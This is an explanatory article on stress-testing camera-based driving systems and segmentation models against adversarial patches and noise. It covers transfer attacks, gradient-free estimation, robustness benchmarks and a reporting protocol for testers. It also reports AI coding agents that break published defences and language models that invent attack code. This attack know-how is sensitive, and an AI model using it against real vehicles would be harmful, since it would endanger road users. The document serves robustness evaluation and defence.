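*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a longer attack, in which another vehicle gradually leads a camera-based car off its planned route. Its physical test used a Donkey Car, a small model car for hobbyists and researchers. The test shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but not that it works on a full-sized commercial vehicle.

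### What carries over to segmentation

The success rate on commercial cars doesn't tell us how often attacks on segmentation models would succeed. In a sign attack, the attacker changes the surface of the sign they want to hide. To erase a pedestrian from a label map, an attacker usually has to put a patch elsewhere in the scene and change the labels of the pedestrian's pixels from there. The patches of Rossolini and colleagues did this poorly, although a model with global attention might be easier to attack. Segmentation also has no single outcome to count, such as whether a sign is detected, because an attack may change the labels of only half of an object's pixels.

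Repeated chances also matter for cars, but whether they help the attacker depends on how the car uses the labels. If a car brakes as soon as one frame shows a fence across the road, a false fence has to appear only once. If the car waits for five frames in a row to agree, the false fence has to appear in all five. With an independent 50% chance in each frame, the attack succeeds over five frames 96.9% of the time under the first rule and 3.1% under the second. Waiting for five frames to agree also makes real obstacles easier to hide, because erasing an obstacle from one of the five would be enough to delay braking.

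Cars may also combine the camera with radar, lidar or a map, which could correct a false label or override a correct one. None of these patch studies attacked the segmentation model inside a commercial car. The closest evidence comes from the printed poster test, where the effect was mostly local even though the researchers had full access to the model.

### Attacks outside research

All the attacks described above were tests by researchers, so they don't show how often anyone has tried an attack on a public road. A count of known incidents would also be a poor measure, because a car that misses a patched sign behaves much like one that misses a faded sign, and investigators might not look for an adversarial pattern. To tell the two cases apart, they would need the camera images from that moment and probably the model too.

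Attackers also have easier methods that need no surrogate model. Someone who wants cars to miss a STOP sign can cover it or take it down, which also works on human drivers. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A lack of known attacks with adversarial patches could mean that few people have a reason to use them, or that nobody has recognised the attacks.

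Even if no one outside research has ever exploited a weakness in these systems, that doesn't show they are secure. Wang and colleagues tested four cars, and one missed the STOP sign in every run with two of the six patterns. They reported the results to that car's manufacturer.

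## What can a stress test show about an unknown target?

A tester learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one. The two successful sign attacks on commercial cars proved that one car had a weakness, but the 28 failed ones didn't prove that any car was sound.

Suppose a tester thinks it 90% likely that a system has a weakness, and that the attack would expose such a weakness with probability s. If the attack never succeeds on a sound system, the probability after a failed attack is:

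P(weakness | attack failed) = 0.9(1 − s) / (0.9(1 − s) + 0.1)

If an attack that exposes one weakness in ten (s = 0.1) fails, the probability that the target has a weakness falls from 90% to 89%. If an attack that exposes nine in ten fails, the probability falls to 47%. If either attack succeeds, it rises to 100%. With a transfer attack on an unknown target, s depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, which the tester doesn't know.

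### Why a failed attack proves little

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this argument in general terms. They distinguish the risk a model really faces from the risk a test measures:

true risk = average over images of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ within the budget

measured risk = average over images of L(f(A(x)), y)

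Here A(x) is the image the attack produces. It is only one of many images within the budget, so the measured risk can't exceed the true risk. The gap between them, which Uesato and colleagues call "obscurity", is large when the model has many weaknesses that the attack misses.

They looked for such gaps in five published defences for image classifiers. The budgets are in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

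| Defence | Budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the attack by Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards typical training images | 8 | 75% | about 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 47% | 51% |

The denoising network, which cleans each image before an ordinary classifier labels it, had won a competition in which it did well against more than 100 black-box attacks. Its designers had tested it with noise generated by attacking the classifier alone. This is a transfer attack with an unusually good surrogate, because the surrogate is part of the target, yet the noise had almost no effect. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran a standard iterative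 attack through both, accuracy fell to zero.

PixelDefend and JPEG compression give an attacker no useful gradient. For these, the researchers estimated the gradient by nudging the image in random directions and watching the output:

g ≈ v · (J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)) / 2δ

J is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, δ is the size of the change, and v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value. The attack averages the result over many patterns. It needs the system's scores but not its weights, so a tester could also use it on a private system that returns scores and allows enough trial images.

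Adversarial training was the exception. The gradient-free attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and it was the only one of the two to succeed on just 0.2% of images. Agreement between two very different attacks is some evidence that the remaining accuracy is real, though Uesato and colleagues call it "far from conclusive".

When an attack fails on an unknown target, the tester needs to know whether the test would have found weaknesses if there were any. A tester can partly answer this with a positive control, by running the same attack, with the same image processing, on models already known to be weak. If the attack fails on those too, its failure on the target is almost no evidence that the target is robust.

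### Segmentation models that only looked robust

Weak tests have also made segmentation models look more robust than they were. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduces a stronger white-box test called SEA. The paper starts from a flaw in the usual cross-entropy loss, which gives the largest gradients to pixels the model already mislabels. An attack that uses this loss concentrates on those pixels and neglects the ones the model still labels correctly.

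SEA runs three attacks that avoid this. The first uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output and the correct label, whose gradient shrinks as the prediction for a pixel gets worse. The second ignores pixels the model already gets wrong. The third also ignores them, but gives more weight to rare classes, which count as much as common ones in mIoU. Each attack takes 300 steps, starting with twice the permitted budget and tightening the limit in stages, because attacks held to the final limit throughout sometimes got stuck. SEA then picks the most damaging of the three results.

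Croce and colleagues compared SEA with two earlier attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD, giving each 300 steps. The table shows the mIoU remaining on Pascal VOC after each attack for two models trained to resist attacks.

| Model | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT (clean 76.0) | 2/255 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| DDC-AT | 8/255 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PIR-AT (clean 75.9) | 4/255 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
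| PIR-AT | 8/255 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| PIR-AT | 12/255 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

DDC-AT had seemed robust, but SEA reduced its score to almost nothing with a quarter of GenSeg's budget. The older attacks nearly did the same when run for 300 steps, so a tester could have exposed this model without SEA by using a more thorough attack than the early ones.

SEA's advantage is clearer on PIR-AT, the researchers' own model, whose backbone was already robust before segmentation training. At 12/255, the model's score under CosPGD alone is almost five times its score under SEA. At 4/255, the scores under the three attacks are within a point of each other, which suggests that most of the remaining score reflects real robustness. But all three attacks rely on gradients and could miss the same weaknesses. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA includes no black-box attack, so it may overrate a model with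 masked gradients. SEA also uses the pooled mIoU, and Halmosi and colleagues later found that pooled scores can hide the loss of small objects.

A buyer learns very little from hearing only that a supplier used adversarial training. In the same study, Croce and colleagues gave one model design two-step adversarial training. Under attack at 4/255, the model kept an mIoU of 0.1 after 50 passes over the training data and 59.6 after 300.

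SEA needs the target's weights, so only the owner can run it on a private system. An outsider whose transfer attack has failed can ask the owner whether they have run it.

### Twelve figures from three datasets

The GenSeg results look like broader evidence about unknown domains than they are. Zhang and colleagues report twelve relative drops in mIoU across domains, which fall into three groups of four according to the generator's training data:

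| Generator trained on | Smallest drop | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Cityscapes | 28% | 31% | 36% |
| ADE20K | 39% | 43% | 46% |

The average of all twelve figures is 35%. If the figures were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for that average would run from 31% to 39%. But a single training run that happened to go well would raise four of them. Computed from the three group averages instead, the interval runs from 18% to 52%.

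Even the wider interval depends on the assumption that the three datasets are a random sample of the domains a tester might face. But the three are fairly similar, and both targets have the same type of backbone. The figures therefore provide little evidence about satellite images or CT scans, or about a street-scene model with a very different backbone.

Leave-one-domain-out testing makes better use of a few datasets. The tester sets aside one dataset, along with every model trained on it, and uses only the other datasets to choose the attack, the surrogate and the settings. The tester then runs the finished attack only once on the models set aside, and repeats the process with each dataset in turn.

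The GenSeg figures allow a rough estimate of the drop on an unknown target. For example, a tester could treat Pascal VOC as the unknown target, try the Cityscapes generator on ADE20K models and the ADE20K generator on Cityscapes models, and expect the stronger generator to cause a similar drop on Pascal VOC.

| Dataset set aside | Generator chosen | Expected drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
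| Pascal VOC | ADE20K | 44% | 42% |
| Cityscapes | ADE20K | 42% | 44% |
| ADE20K | Cityscapes | 32% | 29% |

The expected drops are close to the actual ones, which is mildly encouraging for predicting results on a fourth dataset of similar photographs. But the test isn't clean, because Zhang and colleagues chose GenSeg's settings using models trained on Cityscapes. A stricter test would also set aside whole families of backbones and pre-training data, to rule out help from a shared origin.

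The three actual drops average 38%, but their range, 29% to 44%, is more useful. Drops of 5% and 71% would have the same average but describe a much less predictable attack. The worst case is the smallest drop for someone claiming that the attack works in any domain, and the largest for a company claiming that its system will hold up. The company also has to consider domains that nobody has tried.

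### What fair comparisons found

The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of dataset, and published rankings of attacks are unreliable. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 30 transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 and includes only images that every target model labels correctly before the attack.

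Three of the published attacks average the gradient over many altered copies of the image at each step. A simple baseline beat all three when given the same kind of alterations and the same number of gradient computations. The averaging, which any attack could use, apparently mattered more than the ideas the original papers proposed.

They also combined several known techniques, including random noise, resizing, shifting and a form of momentum. The targets' average accuracy was 91.6% under a plain iterative attack and 42.4% under the combination. NAA, which attacks features, had seemed the best addition to the plain attack, lowering accuracy to 72.7%. Adding it to the combination made almost no difference (42.6%). A technique that improves a weak attack may therefore not improve a strong one.

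Generators did poorly in this benchmark. The best of them, GAPF, reduced average accuracy to 52.9%, while the combined iterative attack made on the same surrogate, a ResNet-152, reduced it to 31.1%. GAPF's effect varied widely between targets. It reduced the accuracy of VGG-19, a convolutional network, to 6%, slightly lower than the iterative attack did, but left two vision transformers at 86%. A tester could therefore judge GAPF excellent or nearly useless, depending on whether they tried it only on older convolutional networks or only on transformers.

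In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues also found that some newer attacks had lower success rates than older ones. At a budget of 16/255, VMI-FGSM, an iterative attack from 2021, averaged 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Generators did better here than in TA-Bench. The feature attack by Nakka and Salzmann, which TA-Bench didn't include, averaged 75.1%, about twice the rate of the standard momentum attack but below the 91.2% of the strongest iterative attack. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing types of attack directly, partly because attackers can combine them.

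Li and colleagues tuned the attacks on one group of models and then tested them on 15 others, where the main conclusions held. The GenSeg tests lacked this safeguard. In both benchmarks, however, the attacker has a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset, so the rankings may not apply when the target's domain is unknown.

### What a generator is good for

A generator is most useful as a low-compute first check. Running SEA on 1,000 images takes 900,000 gradient steps through the target, while a trained generator needs one pass per image. If the generator causes serious errors, the tester has found a weakness and may not need to run SEA.

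A generator also suits regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a system is worse than the last. A company that retrains its model every month could run the same generator at the same budget each time and investigate whenever the drop in accuracy grows. Saved images from an iterative attack would also work, but a generator can attack newly recorded footage too, with very little computation.

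A smaller drop in performance after retraining is harder to interpret. Suppose the developers add the generator's images to their training data, and the drop falls from 40% to 10%. The model may have become more robust, or it may only have learned to handle that generator's style of noise. If a generator the developers have never used still causes a 38% drop, the second explanation is much more likely.

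A defence that stops noise from one generator can fail against noise from another. Wang and colleagues tested the denoising network that Uesato and colleagues had broken. Noise from a generator called ADA caused errors on only 1.4% of images behind this defence, while noise from Nakka and Salzmann's generator caused errors on 97.3%. ADA fooled the undefended classifier VGG-16 on 89.4% of images, so it isn't a weak attack in general. A team that tested the defence only with ADA would have thought it worked.

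The final test should include attacks that developers have never seen, and a generator should no longer count as a test once its images have been used in training. Developers can also look for weaknesses during training. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adapts a method from privacy research that uses specially chosen examples, called canaries, as worst-case probes. It reports systematic weaknesses that standard robustness tests missed. Because the method works during training, it is a tool for developers rather than outsiders.

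### Can AI agents write the stronger attacks?

The attacks that broke the defences tested by Uesato and colleagues were adaptive, meaning someone had studied each defence and designed an attack to fit it. This used to take an expert, but AI agents can now do part of the work, at least for classifiers.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gives agents the code of defences against adversarial images and asks them to break each one. It has 24 defences written as clean exercises and 51 in the original researchers' own code. Earlier general-purpose coding agents broke none of them. The version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, reports that several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. That model dates from May 2025, and current ones are much better at programming, so these figures probably understate what agents can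 do now.

Other systems use language models to invent or tune attacks. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), a model writes attack code and revises it based on how well it works. The targets were classifiers that keep learning new classes from a few examples. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 70% on the original classes and 45% on the new ones, far more than standard attacks did. *ARMOR++* (2026) targets deepfake detectors, using one model to examine the image and another to mix and adjust existing attacks. *Claudini* (2026), which covers attacks on language models, argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum standard for testing any defence.

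None of this work attacks segmentation models, but the approach should apply to them too, because an agent needs only code to edit and a score to improve. That weakens a system owner's excuse that adaptive testing costs too much. Outsiders benefit less, because an agent without access to the target still has to work on surrogate models.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure for their purpose. It also requires suppliers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as adversarial examples. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the supplier has set in advance. The Act does not specify an attack, budget or pass mark for these tests.

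As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to a list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the current text may differ. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules, but future versions of those rules must take the Act's requirements into account.

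In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. It also recommends that they document how far their results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. For a segmentation model, those conditions include its domain.

### A protocol for testers

Since neither text says how to run an attack, testers have to set their own rules and publish them with the results. For a segmentation model whose domain is unknown, a useful report would cover the following:

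1. The claim. Before the test, write down the system's version, the images, the budget and what will count as a failure.
2. The tester's knowledge. List what the tester knew or guessed about the target's backbone, pre-training, images and classes.
3. The attacks. Use at least two generators and a well-tuned iterative attack, each with several surrogates, and state the computing cost. Train each generator more than once, so that a lucky run doesn't pass for a better method.
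4. The controls. Run random noise of the same strength on the target, and run the attacks on models known to be weak.
5. The files. Save the attacked images in an ordinary format, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and send them through the system's normal processing. In TA-Bench, restoring the targets' usual resizing and cropping raised their average accuracy under a plain attack from 86.2% to 87.8%.
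6. The scores. Give the clean score and the score under attack, both pooled and image by image, with separate figures for the classes that matter most.
7. The range. Set aside datasets and backbones in turn, and report every result, including the smallest and largest drops.
8. The owner's test. If the owner is taking part, add a white-box attack such as SEA and an adaptive attack on the whole system, including any denoiser or monitor.

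A tester should claim no more than the test supports. After a success, the tester might write, "At 8/255, the strongest of five attacks lowered the IoU for pedestrians from 80% to 45% in version 3.2." After a failure, the tester might write, "Five attacks on four surrogates lowered no class's IoU by more than 3 points. The same attacks lowered IoU by 30 to 50 points on the control models. We had no access to the weights and ran no adaptive attack." A reader of the second statement can see that the system passed a reasonable screening and which attacks the tester did not try.
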